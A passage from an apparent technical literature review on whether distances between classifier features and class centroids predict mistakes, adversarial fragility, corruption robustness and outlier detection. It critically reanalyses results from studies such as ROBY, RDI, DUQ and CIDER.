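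Among very confident predictions, the distance can rank inputs in the wrong order. Another six, with a probability of 0.993, was only 0.0015 from its centroid. The centroid is an average, so it lies slightly inside the corner, and a six with a probability of exactly 1 would be farther from it. Neither paper compares the distance with softmax confidence, so there is no evidence that the distance finds mistakes better.

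### Feature distance and the network's own mistakes

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that simple scores based on softmax probabilities were best at detecting a classifier's mistakes. Distance between feature vectors could in principle still help, because features contain information that the softmax probabilities leave out.

The Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis score provides a possible reason. If all classes are equally common and have the same covariance, the chance that the nearest class is wrong depends only on how much farther away the other centroids are. Suppose two classes have centroids at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), with a variance of 1 in every direction. An input at (2, 5) is 5 units from the nearest centroid but has only a 0.03% chance of belonging to the other class. An input at (0.1, 0) has a 40% chance, even though it is only 1.9 units from the nearest centroid.

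The problem gets worse with more features because, as with near outliers, the directions that don't matter add noise. An input on the boundary between the two classes deviates by 2 in the one direction that matters, which contributes 4 to the squared distance instead of the usual 1. With 512 features, the extra 3 is small compared with the random variation from the other 511.

If real features followed this model exactly, distance would add no information beyond correctly calculated probabilities. It can help only where features depart from the model, for example on inputs so different from the training data that the softmax probabilities are unreliable.

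*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* tests such inputs. The study trained 50 small ResNets to recognize ten kinds of vehicle in simulated radar images with heavy noise added. It flagged outliers with the nearest-neighbour score described earlier, using $k = 1$ and a threshold set to flag about 1% of images like those in training. This tests the same idea as centroid distance with a different measure.

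For four of the networks, A to D, the study reports accuracy separately for accepted and flagged images. Each cell gives the accuracy on accepted images first:

| Test images | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated, with noise | 95.9% / 82.7% | 94.0% / 69.2% | 94.5% / 80.0% | 96.4% / 74.4% |
| Simulated, without noise | 98.9% / 98.2% | 83.2% / 91.7% | 99.9% / 98.3% | 96.1% / 93.2% |
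| Real radar | 76.3% / 52.2% | 84.7% / 68.6% | 82.8% / 72.3% | 91.7% / 77.8% |
| Real radar, steeper angle | 35.7% / 25.0% | 61.5% / 68.3% | 71.4% / 38.7% | 100.0% / 79.8% |

The paper concludes that outlier detection can't serve as a proxy for accuracy, which is right when comparing whole datasets. Network A flagged 66% of the noise-free simulated images as outliers but classified 98.4% of them correctly. It flagged only 30% of the real images and classified 69.0% of them correctly. The noise-free images were unfamiliar to the network because it was trained on noisy ones, but they were easy to classify.

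Distance tracks accuracy better within a dataset. On the noisy simulated images and on the real images from the usual angle, all four networks were 10 to 25 percentage points less accurate on the flagged images than on the accepted ones. The results for the steeper angle are less reliable because each network accepted at most 21 of those images.

Even where the network was less accurate on flagged images, the detector missed most mistakes. On the noisy simulated images, only 28 of network A's 435 mistakes were on flagged images. On the real images, the detector flagged 30% of the images and caught 47% of the mistakes, whereas flagging the same number at random would have caught about 30%. The paper doesn't report how many mistakes softmax confidence would have caught on the same images.

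### Are unusual examples easier to attack?

For the second kind of failure, where a correct prediction changes under a small alteration, Carlini and colleagues provide some of the most relevant evidence. They scored images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by how well each image represents its dataset. They used five measures:

- **Adversarial distance:** the size of the smallest change an attack could find that alters the predicted class.
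- **Holdout retraining:** how much the prediction changes when the network continues training on data that doesn't include the image.
- **Ensemble agreement:** how similar the outputs of many different networks are for the image.
- **Confidence:** the average top softmax probability across those networks.
- **Private training:** how strongly training can suppress the influence of individual examples before networks stop classifying the image reliably.

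All five measures correlated strongly with one another overall. On the three datasets of small images, adversarial distance correlated very strongly with holdout retraining. On ImageNet, it correlated most strongly with ensemble agreement and confidence. When people picked the worst of nine random MNIST digits, about 25% of their choices came from the 10% of images with the smallest adversarial distances, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

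So images that are unusual by other measures also tend to be fragile. But none of the five measures is a distance between feature vectors, such as distance to a centroid. Carlini and colleagues suggest that adversarial distance and holdout retraining agree because both measure how close an image is to the decision boundary, adversarial distance by moving the image towards the boundary and holdout retraining by shifting the boundary. The correlation therefore doesn't establish that distance from a class centroid affects fragility.

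The measures also disagree about many individual images, including the handwritten ones and some from Fashion-MNIST. Networks had apparently memorized certain odd-looking shirts, including some that look like dresses or shorts, and classified them with high confidence even though the images ranked low on measures related to the decision boundary.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, come closer to testing centroid distance. They studied adversarially trained networks. For each test image $x$, they calculated the average distance from its features $h(x)$ to those of the $k$ nearest training images:

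$$D(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \|h(x) - h(x_{(i)})\|.$$

Attacks succeeded more often on test images with a large $D$. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, most test images were close to the training data, and the networks resisted attacks on them well. On CIFAR-10, robustness declined steadily with distance. The pattern was similar with features from an ordinary network or a robust one, and changing $k$ made little difference.

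Zhang and colleagues also altered the images by multiplying every pixel value by a constant $\alpha$ close to 1 and adding a constant $\beta$ close to 0. With pixel values from −0.5 for black to 0.5 for white, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.05$ would leave white unchanged and turn black into dark grey. The networks classified the altered digits about as accurately as before, but much smaller adversarial changes could now fool them. Zhang and colleagues call such images blind spots because the training data don't cover them, and they estimate that about half of the CIFAR-10 test images are already blind spots.

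This experiment is more informative than a correlation, because the same digit becomes fragile when only its contrast and background change. Part of the effect is trivial, since even if a network ignored contrast completely, reducing the contrast by 10% would shrink the smallest successful change by 10%. A much larger drop needs another explanation, plausibly a lack of similar training images. But Zhang and colleagues note that a shift too small to detect in feature space may still destroy robustness, so a detector that measures feature distance could miss some blind spots.

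An image can have a small nearest-neighbour distance but a large centroid distance, for example if it belongs to a small, dense group at the edge of its class. If robustness depends on whether similar images were in the training set, as Zhang and colleagues argue, the network should still be robust on such an image.

### Distance from the centre or closeness to the boundary?

Even a strong correlation between centroid distance and fragility may exist only because centroid distance is a rough proxy for the feature margin. An input very close to its centroid can't be near the decision boundary, but inputs at the same distance from their centroid can have very different margins.

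The margin itself is a good predictor in many robust networks. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, used the logit margin, which is the difference between the two highest logits. The feature margin with respect to a rival class $j$ is

$$\frac{f_i(x) - f_j(x)}{\|w_i - w_j\|},$$

where $i$ is the predicted class, $f_i(x)$ and $f_j(x)$ are the logits, and $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the weight vectors of the last layer. If all pairs of weight vectors are equally far apart, as in complete neural collapse, the logit margin is simply the feature margin multiplied by a constant.

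Ngnawé and colleagues estimated the smallest change that alters the prediction for every test image in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (10,000 each). They used FAB, an attack that searches for the nearest point on the decision boundary. To check the estimates, they compared the robust accuracy measured by a standard set of attacks with the share of test images that were correctly classified and needed a change larger than 8/255. The two figures differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100.

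They then calculated Kendall's rank correlation between the logit margin and the smallest change. This correlation is 1 if both rank the images in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. It was strong for nearly all the robust networks they tested and reached 0.86, which means about 93% of image pairs were in the same order. The logit margin was also good at identifying the images that an attacker could flip within 8/255, and it takes no computation beyond the ordinary prediction.

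In two CIFAR-10 networks, the logit margin correlated much more weakly with the smallest change that causes misclassification, and it failed to identify many fragile images. For these networks, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small additional model to estimate that change from the features, and its estimates were more accurate. The features therefore held information about fragility that the logit margin lacked. Centroid distance might capture some of this information, but the additional model could combine the features in any way and didn't need to use distance.

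*When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) also links misclassification to closeness to the class boundary. The study used artificial images of curves, for which the true boundary is known. Limiting attacks to realistic images, or adding small alterations to the training data, made the attacks over 90% less effective. The remaining attacks worked only on a limited group of images, which were closer to the true boundary and harder for people to classify. This result supports margin as a predictor of misclassification more directly than it supports centroid distance.

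### The test that would settle it

Hess and colleagues derived their explanation for fragile predictions from an inequality, and the studies above measure either a different distance or the margin. A direct test would record the centroid distance, logit margin, predicted class and smallest change to the image that alters the prediction for every correctly classified test image. It should use test images because training features may have collapsed onto their centroids, which would leave little variation in distance.

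The raw correlation between distance and smallest change wouldn't be enough. Let $d$ be the centroid distance, $s$ the smallest change and $m$ the logit margin. The partial correlation measures how closely $d$ and $s$ are related after accounting for $m$:

$$r_{ds\cdot m} = \frac{r_{ds} - r_{dm}\,r_{sm}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{dm}^2)(1 - r_{sm}^2)}}.$$

Suppose margin and smallest change have a correlation of 0.86, as in the best case that Ngnawé and colleagues found, and distance and margin have a correlation of −0.7. If the raw correlation between distance and smallest change is −0.6, the partial correlation controlling for margin is almost exactly zero. Distance then adds almost nothing to a prediction based on the margin, even though the raw correlation looks like good evidence that distant inputs are fragile. If the raw correlation is −0.8 instead, the partial correlation is −0.54, and distance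 adds a lot to the prediction.

We also have to do the calculation separately for each class. Suppose handwritten ones lie 1 to 2 units from their centroid, and the smallest change that gets them misclassified shrinks from 0.6 to 0.5 as that distance grows. Suppose eights lie 4 to 5 units from their centroid, and the smallest change shrinks from 1.1 to 1.0. Within each digit, the more distant images are easier to misclassify. If we pool the two digits, the more distant images look harder to misclassify, because the eights are both farther out and more robust than the ones.

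The test should include both robust and ordinary networks, because a correlation in a robust network might not carry over to an ordinary one. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that in a network with no robust accuracy, every image is close to the decision boundary, so differences in the smallest change needed to alter the prediction may mean little. The test should also try several of the distances described earlier, because they rank inputs differently.

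Attacks can also introduce error by overshooting the smallest change needed to cause a misclassification. If they overshoot more on some kinds of image, those images will look more robust than they are. Running several attacks and keeping the smallest successful change for each image would reduce this problem.

A second measure of robustness could check whether the result depends on using the worst-case change to an image. In *Persistent Classification*, Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024) add random Gaussian noise to an image and find the largest noise level up to which at least a chosen share of the noisy copies, usually 70%, keep the original class. If the boundary is flat and the smallest adversarial change has length $s$, the noise level for a 70% share is about $1.9s$ per pixel. For a 784-pixel digit, the noise has a total length of about $53s$. It can be this much longer than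 $s$ because most of it points in directions that don't lead towards the boundary.

If the decision boundary is flat, robustness to random noise and robustness to attacks rank images in the same order. The rankings can differ if a narrow region of another class extends close to an image, because an attacker can find that region but random noise will rarely land in it. Centroid distance might then predict robustness to noise but not to attacks.

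Much of the material for such a test already exists. Ngnawé and colleagues have published their code, and most of their networks are publicly available, so a researcher would mainly need to add the centroid distances. Carlini and colleagues released their scores, including the adversarial distances, for every image they studied. They found that the rankings stayed broadly the same with a different network design, so a rougher first comparison could combine their scores with centroid distances from another network.

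## Are classes and models with tighter clusters more robust?

Models whose classes are far apart relative to their spread are often more robust, but tightness alone predicts little about robustness. Some studies report strong correlations between cluster structure and robustness, and others report almost none. The studies disagree partly because they measure different things, and partly because each compares only a few models, which also differ in accuracy, size and design.

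### Twelve ImageNet models

*Estimating the Robustness of Classification Models* (Ho, Pfreundt and colleagues, 2021) compared 12 networks trained on ImageNet, from the early convolutional network AlexNet to DeiT-S, a small transformer. It defined a model's robustness as its average accuracy across 19 kinds of image corruption at five severities, divided by its accuracy on clean images. AlexNet's accuracy dropped from 56.4% to 20.2%, so its robustness was 0.36. DeiT-S was the most robust, at 0.71.

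They first tried to predict robustness from distances between the features of clean images. With $\mu$ for the mean of these distances and $\sigma$ for their standard deviation, they defined the overlap between classes as

$$\Delta = (\mu_{\text{within}} + \sigma_{\text{within}}) - (\mu_{\text{between}} + \sigma_{\text{between}}).$$

A low $\Delta$ should mean well-separated classes, but a straight line fitted to the 12 points for $\Delta$ and robustness accounts for only 27% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.27).

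This is weak evidence against a link, because $\Delta$ is a poor measure of separation. Suppose distances within classes are 10 ± 2 and distances between classes are 14 ± 3. Then $\Delta$ is 12 − 17 = −5. If we double all the features and halve the last layer's weights, the network makes the same predictions but $\Delta$ becomes −10. The formula also adds the spread of the between-class distances to their mean, when it should subtract the spread. If those distances were 14 ± 6 instead, more of them would overlap with the within-class distances, yet $\Delta$ would drop to −8, which is supposed to indicate better separation.

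Ho and colleagues then ran k-means on the features and calculated the purity of the clusters, which is the share of images that belong to the most common class in their cluster. If one cluster holds four cats and a truck and another holds three trucks and two cats, the purity is 7/10. Rescaling the features doesn't change the clusters, so purity avoids the first problem. They divided purity by the model's clean accuracy and compared the result with robustness:

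| Predictor | R² with robustness to corruption |
| --- | --- |
| Overlap $\Delta$ | 0.27 |
| K-means purity, relative to accuracy | 0.83 |
| Multicut purity, relative to accuracy | 0.71 |
| Product of both purities, relative to accuracy | 0.87 |

Multicut, a second clustering method, groups images by their pairwise distances without a preset number of clusters. Its purity is hard to interpret because purity doesn't penalize extra clusters and would be 100% if every image had its own cluster. For DeiT-T, an even smaller transformer, multicut purity was 91.9%, but a stricter measure that matches each class to a single cluster gave only 33.0%.

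Even the k-means result isn't specifically about tightness. A loose class can form a pure cluster if the other classes are far enough away.

### Accuracy as a common cause

The more accurate of the 12 models also tended to be more robust and to have purer clusters. The accuracies that Ho and colleagues report give an R² of 0.71 between clean accuracy (the ordinary test score) and robustness. Ranking the models by clean accuracy puts 56 of the 66 pairs in the right order of robustness, compared with 59 for k-means clustering. Clean accuracy therefore predicts most of what the clustering predicts about robustness.

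Clustering may still help predict robustness after accounting for accuracy, since the partial correlation between relative k-means purity and robustness is about 0.64. But much of this comes from the three least robust models, AlexNet and two versions of VGG, which are all early designs. Without them, the partial correlation drops to about 0.30, and the R² for k-means purity from 0.83 to 0.48.

Dividing both quantities by accuracy could create a correlation by itself, since it raises both ratios for less accurate models. That can't be the main explanation here, because the less accurate models had lower ratios.

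The link was weaker for adversarial attacks. R² with the combined purity score peaked at 0.66 for DeepFool and 0.44 for FGSM. It was lower for very weak attacks, which hardly affected any model, and for very strong ones, which defeated them all. These figures are imprecise because there were so few models. If we treat the models as independent, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.20 to 0.89 for DeepFool and 0.02 to 0.80 for FGSM. Both intervals overlap with the one for corruption, so the experiment doesn't firmly show that cluster structure predicts robustness to corruption better than robustness to attacks.

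### One model, many kinds of corruption

In *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023) held the network fixed and compared corrupted test sets, to avoid differences between models. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, they used 19 kinds of corruption at five severities, for 95 test sets in total. They grouped the images in each set by predicted class, which requires no labels, and calculated each group's centroid.

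Their dispersion score measures how far these centroids are from the overall mean. With $m_j$ images in group $j$, group centroids $\tilde\mu_j$, overall mean $\bar\mu$ and $k$ classes, it is

$$\log \frac{\sum_j m_j \|\tilde\mu_j - \bar\mu\|^2}{k-1}.$$

The first score's R² with the error rate, averaged over three network designs, was 0.972 on corrupted CIFAR-10 and nearly as high on two datasets with more classes. The second score measured compactness, using the squared distance from each image to the centroid of its predicted class. It was largely unrelated to the error rate for the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.

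To see how this can happen, suppose a network has one feature, with cats centered at 0, trucks at 10, a standard deviation of 1 in each class and a decision boundary at 5. Fog reduces the contrast between the classes and moves the cats to 4 and the trucks to 6, without changing the spread. The network now misclassifies about 16% of the images. But if we group the images by predicted class, the clusters look tighter, with a standard deviation of 0.8 instead of 1, because each misclassified image joins the class it now resembles. The distance between the centroids shrinks much more, from 10 to 2.3.

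Distance from the training data was also an incomplete guide to accuracy. Xie and colleagues measured it with the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets of features. Two corrupted test sets had almost the same distance, 223.36 and 224.04, but the ResNet-50's accuracy was 61.06% on one and 46.99% on the other. The distance was still informative, with an average R² of 0.874 across all the CIFAR-10 test sets and the three network designs.

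The dispersion score predicted error poorly on adversarial images. Xie and colleagues fitted a line between score and error on the corrupted images, then used it to predict the error on images attacked with PGD. The mean squared error was 1.359, compared with 0.847 to 0.933 for four existing methods. The attack had pushed images into the wrong groups and moved those groups further apart, so the score made the network look more accurate. Similarly, Su and colleagues found that attacked images jump to the wrong class's centroid. When Xie and colleagues normalized the features and grouped the attacked images by their true classes, the mean squared error fell to 0.483, but the true classes aren't known in practice.

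These results show that corruption and attacks can change cluster structure in opposite ways, so a score that works for one may fail for the other. We can't conclude from them whether a model with more dispersed centroids is more robust than another model, because each comparison involves only one network.

### Ranking models without attacking them

Two scores, ROBY and RDI, use clean images to rank models by adversarial robustness. Their appeal is that they are faster than running attacks. On average, RDI takes about 4 seconds per model, while a PGD attack takes over two minutes.

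Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *ROBY*, combine tightness and separation for each pair of classes. If $r_k$ is the average distance from the members of class $k$ to their centroid $\mu_k$, the score for classes $k$ and $l$ is

$$r_k + r_l - \|\mu_k - \mu_l\|.$$

A lower score should mean a more robust model. (The within-class term in one of the paper's equations would lower the score for loose classes, but the algorithm uses the version given here.) The final score is an average over all pairs, after some rescaling.

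Chen and colleagues tested ten ordinary networks on each of three datasets. The correlation between ROBY and the success rate of PGD attacks ranged from 0.89 to 0.98, and in every test, ranking the ten networks by ROBY gave the same order as ranking them by attack success rate. Accuracy probably doesn't explain this, because the networks for each dataset were similarly accurate. They also trained networks with two layers of 100 to 4,000 units on handwritten digits. As the networks got larger, the attack's success rate fell from 99.98% to 87.3% and ROBY fell from 0.550 to 0.472, while clean accuracy hardly changed.

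Song, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *RDI*, could not reproduce this agreement with their own networks. They blame the rescaling, which they say maps each model's lowest value to 0 and its highest to 1. If one model's class pairs score −10, −8 and −6 and another's score −1, −0.8 and −0.6, both sets become 0, 0.5 and 1, so the two models get the same average.

Their own score, RDI, avoids this step. IntraD is the average distance from images to the centroid of their predicted class, and InterD is the average distance from these centroids to their common centre:

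$$\text{RDI} = \frac{\text{InterD} - \text{IntraD}}{\max(\text{InterD}, \text{IntraD})}.$$

If InterD is 5 and IntraD is 2, RDI is 0.6. Doubling all the features gives 10 and 4, which leaves RDI at 0.6. RDI always lies between −1 and 1, and a higher value should mean a more robust model. Song and colleagues use vectors with one entry per class, so they are probably measuring distances between class scores rather than between the longer feature vectors that most centroid methods use.

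They compared six networks on each of four image datasets: AlexNet, two ResNets, two DenseNets and MobileNetV2. On Tiny ImageNet, they added a vision transformer. They attacked each model with PGD, CW, a variant of FGSM with a random start, and Square Attack, which needs only the model's outputs. RDI ranked the models on every dataset exactly as the average success rate of the four attacks did. Their published figures also make it possible to check how often ROBY and clean accuracy would have put two models in the right order:

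| Dataset | Pairs of models | RDI | ROBY | Clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 15 | 15 | 7 | 4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 15 | 15 | 7 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15 | 15 | 8 | 6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 15 | 15 | 11 | 15 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 21 | 21 | 17 | 20 |

On the last two datasets, RDI adds almost no information about robustness beyond clean accuracy. Part of the reason may be that attack success is defined as the share of attacked images the model gets wrong, which apparently includes images it misclassified before the attack. But accuracy can't fully explain RDI's correct rankings. On the first three datasets, the more accurate model was usually less robust, and RDI still ranked every pair correctly. RDI also ranked five speech recognition models correctly under an audio attack, although the most accurate was the second least robust.

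### How strong were the attacks?

The agreement between RDI and attack success may depend on weak attacks. On CIFAR-10, Song and colleagues allowed PGD to change each colour value by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, but gave it only ten steps of 0.0025. The steps add up to at most 0.025, a quarter of the limit. Under this attack, the ordinary networks kept between 9% and 27% accuracy. Alfarra and colleagues reduced an ordinary ResNet-18 to 0.00% accuracy at the standard limit of 8/255, or about 0.031. If a stronger attack reduced all six networks to zero accuracy, RDI would be ranking equally defenceless models. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, Song and colleagues set the limit at only 0.01.

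Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 attack had the opposite problem. They report a step size of 2 and a limit of 1.0, so in the version of PGD that changes each colour value separately, every step overshoots and lands exactly on the limit, and the attack can't make finer adjustments. A weak attack can still reveal real differences between models, such as how quickly accuracy declines under small changes, but these don't necessarily predict which model would resist a capable attacker.

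Adversarial training is a more demanding test of these scores, because it makes models much more robust without changing their design. Chen and colleagues recalculated ROBY on clean images after adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, it fell by an average of only 0.02, and for one network it rose slightly. Scores varied much more between designs, from 0.21 for an ordinary ResNet-101 to 0.63 for SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network. Adversarial training lowered SqueezeNet's score only to 0.60, so ROBY would still rate it as far less robust than the ordinary ResNet-101, which had no defence. RDI did better in a similar test, rising after adversarial training for almost all models, but Song and colleagues compared each adversarially trained model with its ordinary version, which is easier than ranking different designs.

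### What cluster scores leave out

ROBY's formula for a pair of classes is almost the numerator in Hess and colleagues' Theorem 2, but with the sign reversed and average distances in place of individual ones. The theorem divides this numerator by the Lipschitz constant to get a limit on changes to the input. Neither ROBY nor RDI measures how far the features move when the input changes.

The smooth and steep networks from the earlier example are equally robust but have different RDIs. The smooth network has an IntraD of 2.5 and an InterD of 5.5, so its RDI is 0.55. The steep network puts every image exactly on its class centroid, so its RDI is 1.

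Tight clusters are neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness in real networks. In Su and colleagues' experiments, ordinarily trained networks whose clusters had collapsed misclassified every attacked training image, while networks trained with TRADES were robust without collapsing. Cluster scores may still track robustness among similar networks if those networks stretch distances by similar amounts. This would explain why the scores can rank ordinary models well without measuring robustness in general.

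### Does training separate the classes?

Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that a layer's incoming connections are more informative than distances between its outputs. A connection with weight $w_{ij}$ that carries activation $a_j$ contributes $w_{ij}a_j$ to the unit it feeds. For each image, they mark the connections whose contributions exceed a threshold. They then calculate how often each connection is marked for each class and how much these frequencies differ between classes.

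For InceptionV3, a convolutional network, the average difference between classes was 0.008 before training and 0.365 after training on ImageNet. After training on randomly shuffled labels, which the network could only memorize, it was just 0.012. The average Euclidean distance between the activations of images from different classes was 13.6 before training, 15.7 after normal training and 29.6 after training on random labels. By this measure, the network that had learned nothing useful appeared to have the best-separated classes. In the other two networks tested, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, normal training reduced this distance.

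Scale explains part of this, because distances within classes changed along with those between them. Dividing the between-class distance by the within-class distance gives these ratios:

| Network | Untrained | Random labels | Normal labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InceptionV3 | 1.017 | 1.011 | 1.012 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.019 | not tested | 1.032 |
| Vision transformer | 1.097 | not tested | 1.342 |

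Removing the effect of scale helps, since normal training now improves separation in two of the three networks. But it still doesn't improve separation in InceptionV3, so distance is still not a reliable measure.

Khaitan and Banerjee's measure of separation also fell when they replaced the photographs with drawings, toys and other renditions of the same objects, from 0.365 to 0.064 for InceptionV3. They treat separation as a proxy for robustness but don't test whether trained models with more separation lose less accuracy or resist attacks better. InceptionV3 had three times as much separation as the vision transformer, but this alone doesn't show that it is more robust.

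### Differences between classes

Comparing classes inside one model removes differences in design and training, and one dataset can supply hundreds of classes. Li, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Large-Scale Audio Visual Learning*, did this with AudioSet, a collection of sound clips in 527 classes. For each class, they calculated the density of examples in the outer part of the cluster. If the class has $n$ examples, the farthest is at distance $R$ from the centroid, and a share $\tau$ of them lies within distance $R_\tau$, the density is

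$$\frac{(1-\tau)\,n}{\log V(R) - \log V(R_\tau)},$$

where $V$ is the volume of a ball with the given radius. They then attacked the model with PGD and recorded the share of its performance that each class lost. Denser classes tended to lose less, though the paper gives no correlation coefficient. Simple sounds such as sirens and bells were more robust than complex ones such as traffic.

This is some of the most direct evidence that tighter classes are more robust, but the formula mixes tightness with class size. In a space with $d$ dimensions, the denominator equals $d\log(R/R_\tau)$, so it depends only on the cluster's shape. The numerator grows with the number of examples, so a class with 10,000 clips gets ten times the density of a class with 1,000 clips and the same shape. Since a network may also learn common classes better, the amount of training data could explain both the density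 and the robustness. The formula is very sensitive to a single stray example. With $R_\tau = 8$, moving the farthest clip from a distance of 10 to 12.5 halves the density.

Distances between classes might also predict which wrong class an attacked image ends up in. *Identifying Classes Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (Pan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2019) tested this with FGSM on four small classifiers. Three of the four distance measures it compared used class centroids. The fourth, which performed best, counted the steps from neighbour to neighbour between an example and the other class. Its predictions of the four classes most likely to receive attacked images were 99.9% and 94.4% accurate for two CIFAR-10 models, 64.8% for Fashion-MNIST and 55.3% for MNIST. If accuracy means the share of attacked images that land in one of the four classes, picking four of the ten at random would score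 about 40%, so the MNIST result is a modest improvement. The paper defines its feature space by the input values, so the distances may not reflect the network's learned features.

The data themselves can make classes both tight and robust. Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, built three datasets that each had 11 classes and 1,000 training images per class, and trained a ResNet-50 on each:

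- In the first, the classes were photo-editing styles applied to the same pictures, so images in different classes were often more alike than images in the same class.
- The second used ordinary ImageNet classes.
- The third consisted of random pixels, with a separate range of brightness for each class.

Under FGSM, accuracy held up better on datasets with a higher ratio of between-class to within-class distance. It held up best on the brightness classes and worst on the editing styles. Making the brightness ranges overlap reduced robustness. The brightness classes are robust because each range covers about 24 of the 256 brightness levels, so changing a typical image's class takes a shift of about 12 levels in every pixel, more than the standard limit of 8.

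Because the experiment changed the data deliberately, it is stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation between existing models. But the cause is the distance between the images, not between their features. Images that are far apart can give a network both well-separated clusters and robust predictions, even if tightening the clusters on the same images would not make the network more robust.

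## What happens when a network is trained to keep inputs near centroids?

Training a network to keep features near their class centroids can improve outlier detection, mainly when the training also spreads the centroids apart or stops the network from discarding differences between inputs. Pulling features towards their centroids without doing either sometimes makes detection worse. Such training also makes networks look much more robust in weak tests, but the gains tend to shrink or vanish under stronger attacks.

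In these experiments, researchers change the training objective and observe the effect. But a new objective usually changes several things at once, so tighter clusters may not be the reason for a better result.

### DUQ: a pull towards centroids and a penalty

DUQ, which predicts the class with the nearest centroid, converts each distance into a score between 0 and 1. For class $c$, it multiplies the feature vector $h$ by a learned matrix $W_c$ and compares the result with the centroid $e_c$, which has $n$ entries:

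$$K_c = \exp\left(-\frac{\|W_c h - e_c\|^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right).$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$, the score is 1 at the centroid, 0.61 if every entry is off by 0.1, and 0.01 if every entry is off by 0.3. The loss for an input of class $y$ is

$$-\log K_y - \sum_{c \neq y} \log(1 - K_c),$$

which is low only if the input is near its own centroid and far from the others.

DUQ adds a penalty on how strongly the total score reacts to the pixels of the input $x$:

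$$\lambda\left[\Big\|\nabla_x \sum_c K_c\Big\|^2 - 1\right]^2.$$

This penalty limits sensitivity from both sides and also works against complete collapse. An image's score $K_y$ is at its maximum at the centroid of its class, so the gradient of that score is zero there. The other scores are normally close to zero at that point and hardly change, so the image incurs a penalty of about $\lambda$.

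*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* reports the following AUROCs for two pairs of datasets:

| Method | CIFAR-10, house numbers as outliers | Fashion-MNIST, handwritten digits as outliers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax network | 0.906 | 0.843 |
| Five softmax networks combined | 0.933 | 0.861 |
| DUQ without the penalty | 0.861 | 0.948 |
| DUQ with the penalty | 0.927 | 0.955 |

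On CIFAR-10, the pull towards centroids did worse than softmax until the penalty was added. The paper suggests that images within a CIFAR-10 class vary a lot, so pulling them together pushes the network to discard many of their differences. On Fashion-MNIST, the pull alone produced nearly all of the improvement, and a much heavier penalty lowered the AUROC to 0.934, below the result without a penalty.

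On CIFAR-10, the penalty reduced accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2% and raised the time for one pass through the training data from 27 to 103 seconds. It also lacks a full theoretical justification, because it acts only on the direction in which the total score changes fastest. The network can still be insensitive to changes in every other direction.

DUQ has been hard to scale up. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) describes a failed attempt to train it to a reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with a ResNet-50. The paper attributes the failure to the gradient penalty and uses spectral normalization instead. This worked with careful tuning, but two competing methods trained more stably and gave better final results. The uncertainty estimation library *probly* (2026) still includes DUQ, with the original kind of penalty.

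### CIDER: spreading the centroids apart

CIDER, a training method from Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, scales features to unit length and uses two losses. The compactness loss pulls each feature vector $z_i$ towards the centroid $\mu_{y_i}$ of its class:

$$L_{\text{comp}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log \frac{\exp(z_i^\top \mu_{y_i}/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_i^\top \mu_j/\tau)}.$$

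Because the other centroids appear in the denominator, this loss also pushes features away from them. The dispersion loss pushes the $C$ centroids away from each other:

$$L_{\text{dis}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_i \log \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \exp(\mu_i^\top \mu_j/\tau).$$

The constant $\tau$, set to 0.1, controls how sharply the losses react to angles. With two classes, the dispersion loss is 5 if the centroids are 60° apart and 0 if they are 90° apart. (Ming and colleagues call the centroids prototypes, but they are running averages of the features, rescaled to unit length.)

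Spreading the centroids apart makes outliers that fall between classes easier to detect. Suppose cats and dogs typically lie 21° from their centroids, and a fox lands halfway between the two centroids. If the centroids are 60° apart, the fox is 30° from each, only 9° farther than a typical cat is from its own. If they are 90° apart, the fox is 45° from each, which is 24° farther than a typical cat.

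Ming and colleagues measured these angles on CIFAR-10 test images for three kinds of training. The supervised contrastive loss in the table compares images with one another and pulls together those of the same class, without using centroids.

| Training loss | Average angle between centroids | Average angle from an image to its centroid | Extra angle for outliers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax | 67.2° | 24.5° | 12.0° |
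| Supervised contrastive | 75.5° | 22.1° | 29.9° |
| CIDER | 87.5° | 21.4° | 42.5° |

The last column shows how much farther outliers are from their nearest centroid than normal images are. This gap is 12.6° larger with CIDER than with the contrastive loss, while the classes are only 0.7° tighter, so the improvement probably comes from the wider spacing.

On CIFAR-100, replacing the contrastive loss with CIDER reduced the average FPR95 from 67.2% to 44.4% with Mahalanobis distance, and from 60.2% to 46.9% with nearest-neighbour distance, Ming and colleagues' default. With Mahalanobis distance, FPR95 fell from 79.4% to 11.1% on indoor and outdoor scenes from LSUN, but rose slightly on Places365, from 77.7% to 80.3%.

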